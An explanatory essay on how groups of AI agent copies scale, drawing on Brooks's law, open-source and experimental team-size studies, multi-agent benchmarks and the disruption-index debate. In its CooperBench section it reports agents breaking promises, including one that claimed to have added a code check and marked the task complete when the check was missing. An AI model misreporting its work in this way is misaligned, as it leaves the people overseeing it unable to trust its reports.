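# Team size, cognitive diversity and the limits of running many copies of one AI model

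## What it means to run many copies of one model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it once, at great expense, to produce a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. A thousand computer systems can load and run that file at the same time. AI developers now routinely set many running sessions of one model to work on the same software project, research problem or mathematical proof. It is not obvious how much such a group gains from its size. Teams of people spend time coordinating, duplicate each other's work and make the same mistakes, and groups of sessions have these problems too, in different proportions.

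### What a copy is

A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. It combines the model's weights with a context, which is all the text the session has to work from: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any files the copy has opened, and whatever it has written so far. Every context has a maximum length, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A token averages about three quarters of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company released in November 2026.

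Running a session does not normally change the model's weights. What a copy works out stays in its own context, and other copies can use it only if a person or program passes it on. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), an essay on the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, contrasts model instances with people. Different instances have separate contexts and no shared memory, and many exist only briefly, for one subtask, with no information about how it fits into the larger job.

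Two copies with the same context can still produce different text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. As the newsletter article *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* explains, a higher temperature flattens them, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often, and a lower one favors the most likely token. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5. Each word drawn becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different line of argument, or it can lead only to different wordings of the same idea.

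Anthropic's API reference lists a temperature range of 0 to 1 and notes that results are not fully deterministic even at 0. Customers can no longer adjust temperature on several newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, can do the same. To make copies of these models differ more than they do by default, customers have to vary something else, usually the context.

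An agent is a copy that acts over many steps with tools, such as running code or reading files. It issues a command, reads the result, and chooses the next command. The software that runs agents can be simple. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. A few lines of script started a new Claude session whenever the last one ended. Each session began in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, with the project's files but no context from earlier sessions. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, so "16 agents" here means 16 parallel series of copies.

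A developer can therefore vary a copy's instructions, the documents it reads, the tools it can use and the role it plays. Carlini asked one agent to merge duplicated code, another to speed up the compiler, and another to criticize the design from the perspective of a Rust programmer. The copies still share the same weights, and therefore the same facts, skills, habits and gaps from training. An instruction can bring out a different part of what the model learned, and a document can supply a missing fact, but neither changes the weights. Further training would, but it would produce a different model.

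### Why developers run so many, and how many they run

The usual reason for running many copies of a model is a shortage of people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on verifying that they do) has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They ran nine agents on one such problem at about $22 per agent-hour, and write that in principle thousands in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. This assumes that the thousandth agent would find something useful to do. Anthropic expresses a larger version of the same hope in its constitution for Claude, where it says that many instances working autonomously might fit decades of scientific progress into a few years.

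A more mundane reason to run many copies is that one session can do only one thing at a time, and a large project also has many tasks. Anthropic's coding tool now offers this arrangement as a feature called agent teams, in which a lead session splits up a project and the members share a task list and message each other.

Some reported groups are much larger than Carlini's. Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude coordinated about sixty subagents, agents that another agent starts, to prove a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published the following month, reports that about 10,000 agents running at the same time produced a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in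 finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The work took 88 hours from the first launch, and the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

These runs show that groups of this size can do remarkable work, but they are much weaker evidence of what the size contributed. During its run, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems, gave them the solution to a related problem that a group of nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours, and switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available. Nobody has reported what 1,000 agents would have done with the same help.

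### What a group can do better than one member

A group can divide the work, search more possibilities, and catch errors. These gains are worth keeping apart because they fail for different reasons.

Copies of one model can divide up work that consists of separate tasks. While the compiler that Carlini's agents were writing still failed many separate tests, each agent took a different one. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the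 kernel's files, chosen at random, and leaving only the rest to the new compiler, so that different agents met different bugs.

Dividing work among agents is limited partly by coordination, because somebody has to find pieces that agents can do separately and that fit together afterwards, and partly by the need to do some steps in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and each round depends on the one before. Trammell sees the same structure in AI research, where training runs consist partly of computations that need the results of earlier ones.

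Search is different because one success is enough, so a group can try many approaches when nobody can tell which will succeed. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the fluid problem that call for a proof and others the versions that call for a disproof, and encouraged the groups to explore diverse approaches. It later added the most useful insights from each group to new instructions.

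Duplicated work limits how much many copies of one model can add. Trammell points out that a second team that arrives at the same algorithm adds almost nothing, because everyone can use a single description of it, whereas a second factory making the same shoes doubles the supply. Copies are especially likely to duplicate each other's work, since the same weights tend to produce similar ideas in similar contexts. When Wen and colleagues didn't assign research directions to their agents, the agents soon converged on a few directions.

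Catching errors may become the most important benefit of running many copies, because agents can now produce more than people can read. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms, their word for large groups of agents, little more than a topic and an instruction to make progress. Within weeks, the swarms produced more work than the two researchers estimate they could fully review in less than months. They partly addressed this by having a fresh agent review every result. A fresh agent has not worked on the argument for hours and may notice an error that the first agent missed.

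How much a review helps depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. If two colleagues proofread an invitation and each overlooks a few typing errors through inattention, the second will probably find most of what the first missed. But if both learned at school to write "accomodation" with one m, the second will miss the error too, and so will any other readers who were taught the same spelling. Worse, after ten such readers have approved the invitation, the sender will feel quite sure that the word is spelled correctly.

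Errors of this sort are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce, given how often each reader errs. A shared blind spot is a kind of case that all or nearly all members of a group get wrong. Copies of one model can share blind spots because they all had the same training. Anthropic gives this as one reason in Claude's constitution for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment, since the model operates at scale and its errors can recur across conversations and become harder to correct.

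### Cognitive diversity

When members of a group think differently, they duplicate less of each other's search and share fewer errors. Cognitive diversity means differences in how members represent problems, search for solutions and judge evidence. For example, one engineer might draw a diagram while another writes equations, one might work backwards from the goal while another tries small cases first, and one might trust a simulation that another would want to test in the workshop.

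Demographic diversity, which covers attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity and nationality, is different from cognitive diversity. The two can go together, because people with different backgrounds often have different experiences and learn different things from them, but neither guarantees the other. A man from Norway and a woman from Brazil who graduated from the same engineering program may approach a bridge design in exactly the same way, while twin sisters may approach it differently if one became a physicist and the other a lawyer. There are also good reasons to care about demographic diversity that have nothing to do with solving problems, and they need separate arguments.

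A copy of a model has no age or nationality, though a developer can easily write one into its instructions. Telling one copy to answer as a retired nurse and another as a young banker changes their labels and probably their tone. Developers have to measure whether it also changes which solutions the copies try or which mistakes they miss.

Trammell thinks that AI instances today have much less cognitive diversity than a human research team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. Even if every instance were as smart as Einstein, he argues, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The example can't be tested, but it illustrates how a group of excellent researchers can still lack the member who would have objected. Trammell expects AI teams to become more diverse than human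 ones eventually. Developers can reshape artificial networks far more freely than anyone can reshape a brain, so further training could produce this diversity, though the instances would then no longer be strictly copies.

### How copies differ from a human team

The most obvious advantage of copies is that they all start with what the model already knows. A human newcomer needs years of education and then an introduction to the project. Trammell notes that new instances can begin with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs directly. In practice, developers often do not hand over the full context, so a copy still needs an introduction to the project and may need another a few hours later. Carlini's agents spent significant time orienting themselves in each fresh container, and he had them keep extensive notes on the state of the project for the next session.

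A developer can make exact copies of a model, which no employer can do with an outstanding researcher. The developer can also start several copies from the same point to see how much their results vary. Each copy has the original's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

Copies of one model are at a disadvantage compared with a human team because they share the same training. The members of a human team had different teachers, read different books and learned from different failures. Their errors are still correlated, since people in one field often use the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. The difference is therefore one of degree, and its size has to be measured.

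Copies also lack separate careers and life histories, so only their contexts set them apart. This avoids some problems of human groups. Trammell presumes, for instance, that AI models will not be tempted to leave a leading laboratory and start a competitor. But separate careers are also why human groups have stubborn minorities. Most fields have someone who has spent ten years on an approach that everyone else gave up, and occasionally that person is right.

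## Coordination costs and Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, and the project ran late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification. It covers only projects that are already behind schedule, so it doesn't imply that small teams always beat large ones, though people often cite it for that broader claim. This section therefore examines his argument before applying it to copies of an AI model.

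### The parts of the argument

The book's title refers to the habit of planning projects in man-months. By this measure, a job of twelve man-months takes one person a year or twelve people a month. Anderson (2000), in lecture notes on the book, points out that cost grows as the product of people and months, but progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only if workers can split the task without needing to talk to each other.

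Some tasks can't be divided among people. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women a manager assigns to it. He thought many software tasks were like this because, in debugging, a programmer often has to fix one fault before the next one shows up.

Other tasks can be divided, but the workers have to communicate, and Brooks split that burden into training and intercommunication. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work. Anderson notes that the training effort grows at most in proportion to the number of newcomers. But it comes at a bad time and takes experienced staff away from their own work, because they do the teaching.

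Suppose five programmers have one month of work left. Their manager adds five newcomers, who spend the first month learning and take up half of the veterans' time. At the end of that month half the work remains, and ten people need another week to finish it, so the project ends a week later than it would have without the newcomers. If the five programmers had four months of work left, the same newcomers would let them finish in under three. Adding the newcomers saves time only if the original five have more than a month and a half of work left. On this account, the law holds for late projects because managers tend to add people near the end, when too little work remains to make up the time lost to training. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can absorb about 30 percent more staff a year, according to the book's endnotes (online as O'Reilly's *Notes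 and References*). Faster growth strains the informal communication that keeps people up to date.

As a team grows, the time spent on communication between members rises faster than the time spent on training. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 communication paths, one for each pair. Nine people have 36 paths and 80 people have 3,160, so the larger group has about nine times as many members but 88 times as many paths. If every pair needed half an hour a week, each person would spend four hours a week talking in the group of nine and 39.5 hours, nearly a full working week, in the group of 80.

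Hardly any group uses every possible link between its members. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that n(n − 1)/2 is the maximum number of links, not the number of messages actually sent. If a manager splits 80 people into ten teams of eight and has only the team leads talk across teams, the group needs 28 links within each team and 45 between the leads, or 325 in total. In OpenAI's run on the equations of fluid flow, 10,000 agents, with about 50 million possible pairs among them, sent each other 2.7 million messages. Even if every message had been between a different pair, about 95 percent of the pairs would have had no direct contact.

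A simple formula shows how the parts combine when everyone does talk to everyone. Let s be the hours of work that somebody has to do in sequence, w the hours of work that the group can divide, and c the hours that each member spends on each colleague. A group of n then finishes in

s + w/n + c(n − 1)

hours. With s = 50, w = 1,000 and c = 10, one person needs 1,050 hours, nine people need about 241, and 80 people need about 853. The best size is the square root of w/c, which is 10 people here.

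### Evidence from human teams

A direct test of Brooks's law would require many late projects, with extra staff assigned to some of them at random. Researchers have mostly studied the broader question of how productivity changes with team size. They often study open-source software because the public record shows who changed which line of code and when.

Two groups at ETH Zürich reached opposite conclusions about whether output in open-source projects grows faster than team size. Sornette and colleagues (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, reported that it did in 104 of 164 projects. Scholtes and colleagues (2016) then studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output grew more slowly than team size in all of them. They attributed part of the loss to coordination, which they estimated by how densely the developers on a project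 revise each other's code. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes this measure.

Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two groups had studied projects of different sizes. (Maximilien Ringelmann was a French agricultural engineer who found that each person does less as a group grows.) Most projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50.

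That was only part of the explanation. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) ran each group's method on the other group's projects and found that each method largely reproduced its original result. The 2014 method found faster-than-proportional growth in 55 of the 58 large projects, and the 2016 method found slower-than-proportional growth in 130 of 159 projects from the earlier sample. Sornette and colleagues had apparently kept only the periods in which the relation between size and output was statistically strong, which excluded periods when the relation was flat. Scholtes and colleagues had included each project's first months, when a founder may look enormously productive after uploading a lot of code written earlier. Correcting for both problems and running both methods on all the projects roughly halved the gap between the results.

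In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three studies of this general type, each with four software tools for extracting the data, and the conclusion of one study depended on which tool they used.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev et al., 2022) is the most careful attempt to settle whether members of larger teams produce less, though it is not neutral, since Scholtes is a co-author. The study sampled 201 GitHub projects across ten ranges of team size, from 2 members to 1,711, and compared eight measures of output. Doubling a team's size was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per member, after holding constant the number of colleagues whose code a typical member edited and the share of editing done on other people's code.

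A team that doubles in size and loses 22 to 30 percent of its output per member still produces 40 to 56 percent more in total. If output grows as N to the power λ, this gives a parallelization exponent λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. The larger teams therefore did not show the drop in total output that Brooks predicted for late projects. Gote and colleagues also found lower productivity in teams whose members spent more of their edits on other people's code, which fits the idea that productivity falls because understanding and adjusting to someone else's work takes time. Team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in productivity. These findings don't prove that size causes the loss, because a popular project attracts many casual contributors, who lower the average without slowing anyone down.

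Experiments can avoid that problem. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues recruited people online and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to turn 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines into a map of the damage. Each person's pay depended on the team's performance and their own active time, and nobody told the teams how to organize. The researchers scored each map from 0 to 1, combining the share of the team's reports that were right with the share of real events it found.

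Members of the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. They also shifted toward easier work, such as discarding irrelevant tweets, and away from classifying events. Many members of large teams complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate. The large teams still made the best maps, although each additional person seemed to add less.

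Mao and colleagues then compared the real teams with artificial ones, made by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. Small real teams generally did worse than pools of the same size, but teams of 16 or more did better, with an average score of 0.535 against 0.348. The pools found more of the events at every size, but they also accumulated everybody's mistakes, since an event has one correct report and many possible wrong ones. Part of the large teams' lead therefore exists because nobody removed the wrong reports from the pools. An editor who did so would have helped the pools a lot, though editing is also a form of coordination.

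Some people joined their team a few minutes after it had started, and members often asked each other for help. But everyone had completed the same tutorial beforehand, and no team had to take in newcomers near the end of its work, so the experiment did not test Brooks's law as he stated it. It is good evidence that collaboration can outweigh the costs of size on a task that divides easily, at least in teams whose members start at about the same time. However, only eight of the teams had 16 or more members.

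### Training newcomers that are copies

Copies differ from people most clearly in how newcomers learn about a project, and this difference nearly removes the mechanism that makes late projects later. A new copy still has to learn about the project, as Carlini's agents did from notes at the start of every session. But reading takes minutes, 80 copies can read the same notes at once, and no experienced agent has to stop work to explain them. If the newcomers in the earlier example needed ten minutes of reading and took up nobody's time, they would speed up any project with more than ten minutes of divisible work left.

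Reading the notes still costs money because every copy processes them separately. Newcomers also never learn what earlier copies worked out but didn't write down. Communication may also be more expensive relative to the work than it is for people, who can settle a month of programming in an hour-long meeting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments with groups of agents, observes that passing context to an agent costs about as much as acting on it. A group of agents that communicates a lot therefore has less of its budget left for the work.

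### Two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents divide work and communicate, using 652 programming tasks. Each task consists of two features to add to an existing open-source library. Two agents got one feature each and worked in separate workspaces. They could message each other at any time but could not see each other's changes. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also gave both features to a single agent.

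Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Messages took up as much as 20 percent of the agents' steps. They reduced the number of clashing edits, but pairs that could exchange messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. The agents were reasonably good at agreeing on who would edit which lines. In one case both agents edited only the lines they had agreed on, but the program failed because they had never discussed which values their code should use.

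Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42 percent, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but didn't take it into account. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it had added a check at particular lines and marked the job as complete, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The remaining 26 percent were communication failures, such as questions that the other agent never answered.

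On a smaller set of 46 tasks, which must have been much easier, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with coordination, because if each extra agent brings an extra feature, more features have to work. If features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four. The actual results were worse, so the extra agents probably did interfere with each other.

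The benchmark is deliberately hard for pairs. Khatua and colleagues chose features that affect the same parts of the code, and their own reference solutions conflict in 77 percent of tasks. A sensible manager would give both features to one programmer, as the solo condition does. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents can coordinate by talking when the work has been divided badly. The researchers contrast the agents with human teams, which usually gain from an extra member, but they give no results for human pairs on these tasks.

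### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Comparing the same kinds of team on different tasks shows more clearly how much the division of work matters. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They tested all five arrangements with nine models on four benchmarks (180 configurations) and with eight models on two other benchmarks (80 configurations).

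The teams differed in how their agents communicated. Independent agents work separately, and the software joins their results without checking them. A centralized team has one agent that assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralized team, all agents discuss the task until they agree. A hybrid team combines central control with some direct discussion between agents. The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for the worst and best kinds of team.

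| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents (−0.3 percent), but the effect of using a team depended on the task. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news, another company filings, and a third could assess the effects on operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. These jobs hardly depend on each other. In the Minecraft tasks, agents had to craft objects, and a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one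 to check the inventory, and one to do the crafting. Only the crafting agent had useful work to do, since the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

Independent teams did worst in most of the benchmarks. On average they succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a single agent. This is probably because nobody removed the mistakes before combining the results, which also hurt the artificial teams in the typhoon experiment.

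A tight budget also contributed to the size of the losses. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and a hybrid team about 44, so the team had very few tokens for each turn. Developers who can pay for more tokens don't face this limit, and with a larger budget a team crafting a wall might succeed as often as one agent, only more slowly and at greater expense.

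Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. They describe the statistical effect behind this threshold as directional, and six benchmarks are too few to locate it precisely. Still, what a team can gain on existing tasks must shrink as models improve. If one agent already succeeds 90 percent of the time, even a perfect team can improve on it by only a ninth. Teams therefore become useful mainly on harder tasks.

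The best number of agents is less clear. In tests with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Wu and colleagues had up to 32 agents, all running the Chinese model Kimi K2, build small web applications such as an online shop. Each agent used the fewest tokens on average in teams of around eight. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because the measure leaves out quality and splitting a fixed job among more agents lowers the average almost automatically. Total token use is more informative, and it kept rising as the team grew, although the application stayed the same. Part of the increase may be duplicated work, since copies tend to make identical choices when nobody assigns them different tasks.

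### Larger groups and newer models

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported on groups of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams. Others got a list of teams to form, or a chief executive agent that handed out assignments. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace that human players couldn't follow.

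The models did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic counted how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, roughly the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, merged few of their pull requests, and the proportion merged fell steeply as groups grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. Agents edited the same files, found that their changes conflicted, and abandoned the changes.

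Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because the typical agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also sharing a fair amount of code.

Anthropic describes the agents that kept to their own files as hardly working together. That is a little harsh, because human teams also divide code into separately owned parts to reduce communication, and in the GitHub data, editing other people's code is associated with lower productivity. The approach works if somebody has designed the parts to fit together. Merge rates measure whether agents interfered with each other's work, not whether anyone did that design, so a group can merge nearly everything and still produce a game that nobody would want to play.

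Anthropic's second experiment at first looks far more favorable to coordination. In it, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They had identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. With Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws, while independent agents running the same model, each assigned a different section of code, found 21.

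The totals aren't a fair comparison, partly because the coordinating group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Per token, the group's lead shrinks from nearly thirteenfold to about threefold. The group could also search anywhere, whereas Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to each project's core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core, the group found about 130, or roughly 5 per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents. Anthropic calls the cost per find in the core comparable, which seems fair because the independent agents' figure is based on just 21 flaws.

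The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the coordinating group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. This is a reason to use both. The forum's contribution is much less clear. The coordinating agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but they were also free to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. A developer could give independent agents the same freedom. Separating these effects would require comparing two groups of 45 agents with the same budget and code to search, one with a forum and one without.

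The choice of model seems to have mattered a lot. A coordinating group running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, although Anthropic doesn't say that the group had the same budget. Searching for flaws is also an easy case for any large group, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

### Which costs better models can remove

Many of the failures in these experiments came from a lack of skill. Agents broke promises, ignored questions or abandoned conflicting changes, which a more skilled agent could avoid. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so their CooperBench results probably understate how well current models would cooperate, and Anthropic's merge figures show how quickly these skills can improve.

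Another of Anthropic's tests shows that newer models have become much better at pooling information but still do it imperfectly. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favored the right one. To choose correctly, agents had to mention what only they knew, and the others had to take it seriously. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85 percent of the time, while groups running other models were right 17 to 36 percent of the time. But a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so splitting the information over four contexts made even the best group less accurate. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping the information in one context when it fits.

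Other delays come from the task. In the formula above, better communication reduces c, the hours that each member spends on each colleague. Reducing c a hundredfold, from 10 hours to 0.1, raises the best group size only tenfold, from 10 to 100. The time to finish falls from 240 hours to about 70. Fifty of those 70 hours are the sequential work s, which doesn't depend on c. A faster model would shorten s, but it would do the same for a single agent.

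Carlini's sixteen agents got stuck on the Linux kernel for this kind of reason. They were all working on the same bug, so more cooperation would at most have let fifteen wait while one fixed it. Carlini got them moving again by finding a way to split up the task. A better model might have found it too, but for many research problems, nobody knows whether a comparable way to split the work exists.

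## Team size and discovery in the scientific record

Scientific papers provide far more data on research teams than any experiment could. Each paper lists its authors and the earlier work it cites, and databases record which later papers cite it. The data are observational, since scientists choose their own teams and projects. They can suggest why a larger team might make different discoveries, but they include no teams of AI agents, so they can't show whether the same reasons apply to copies of a model.

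In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents, and found that teams were displacing single authors in nearly all fields. Even in the social sciences, which seldom need large laboratories, the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5 percent in 1955 to 51.5 percent in 2000. Team papers typically received more citations than single-author papers, and this advantage grew over time. Teams also came to write the most highly cited papers in areas where single authors had once written them.

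Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and some of them come from the team that wrote it. Self-citations make up about 3 percent of the citations to an average single-author paper but about 30 percent for papers with 50 or more authors, according to *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). That study is the best-known attempt to find out what kind of work large teams do, rather than how much attention it gets.

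### The disruption index

Wu, Wang and Evans begin with two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, from 1987, introduced self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drive themselves to a point where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. The other, from 1995, reported a Bose–Einstein condensate of sodium atoms, a state of matter that Bose and Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. Most papers that cite the 1987 paper cite none of its references, while papers that cite the 1995 paper almost always cite Bose, Einstein or other predecessors too.

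The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had devised for patents, turns this difference into a number:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. For example, if n_i = 60, n_j = 20 and n_k = 20, then D = (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4.

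The index runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that most people who cite the paper no longer cite what came before it. Wu, Wang and Evans call papers with positive scores disruptive and those with negative scores developing. The 1987 paper scores 0.86, which puts it in the top 1 percent of papers, and the sodium paper scores −0.58, in the bottom 3 percent. The researchers also asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The papers the scholars named as disruptive averaged 0.215, and the ones they named as developing averaged −0.011.

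A low score is no insult. The sodium experiment won a share of a Nobel Prize.

### Small teams and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, but their main comparisons use only 24.2 million papers, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects from GitHub. As teams grew from one member to 50, average disruption fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

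Of single-author papers, 8.6 percent were among the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. Ten-author papers were about 50 percent more likely than average to be among the most cited 5 percent. Disruption declined with team size in about 90 percent of disciplines, and the decline was steeper among highly cited papers. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work in conference proceedings that the database did not include. The study is therefore least informative about the fields closest to AI research.

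Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption fell with team size even when they compared papers by the same person, holding the year and broad field constant. They made this comparison to test whether scientists who join large teams are less inclined to disrupt. In a sample of 10,000 scholars, they replaced the broad fields with a much finer description of each paper's topic, computed from its title and abstract, and got very similar results. They also used the number of figures as a rough way to separate theoretical papers from empirical ones. They concluded that topic and research design explain a small part of the pattern, and that most of it appears when individuals move between smaller and larger teams.

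Small teams also tended to draw on older and less popular work. Among single-author papers, 7.2 percent were in the 5 percent that cite the oldest work, compared with 1.6 percent of papers by ten authors. Large teams more often started from recent, popular results, and their papers were cited quickly, while it often took years for papers by small teams to be cited.

### Longer reference lists

The most serious objection is that D depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a popular textbook. Of the 60 later papers that cited the new paper but none of its original references, 15 cite the textbook, so they move from n_i to n_j. Another 320 papers cite the textbook but have nothing to do with the discovery, and they are added to n_k. D falls from 0.4 to (45 − 35)/420, or about 0.02, although the discovery is the same.

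The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Citation inflation, their term for the growth in the number of citations as papers multiply and their reference lists lengthen, pushes D toward zero over time. They had raised the problem a year earlier in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), and warned that it also distorts comparisons of D with anything else that has grown over time, including team size.

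Petersen and colleagues tested the effect within one period by comparing two formats at the journal *PNAS*, which introduced a longer, online-only format in 2011. Papers in the two formats were similar in team size and citations, but the long ones had 39 percent more references. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. The researchers then analyzed 7.8 million articles, holding the numbers of references and citations constant. Disruption now rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations from teams of two to teams of 25.

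They also object that percentiles make small differences look large. In the 2019 study, a score of −0.0049 puts a paper in the bottom 24 percent and a score of 0.0008 puts it in the top 23 percent, so more than half of all papers lie within a range of 0.006. A drop of many percentile points can therefore reflect a tiny change in citation patterns.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. Lingfei Wu was also the lead author of the 2019 study. Papers by small teams take longer to find readers, so a short window favors large teams. Using the same controls, Lin, Li and Wu also found a positive effect of team size when they counted a few years of citations, but the effect turned negative at about ten years. The same 676,831 papers from 2005 gave opposite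 results with five and with twenty years of citations. This is a good answer about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't rebut Petersen and colleagues' point about its size.

The dispute started again in October 2026 with Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They analyzed 47 million papers and first reproduced the original finding that disruption declines as team size grows. They then deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of reference-list lengths as single authors. After this adjustment, disruption rose with team size whether they counted two years of citations or thirty, so the length of the citation window can't explain the reversal.

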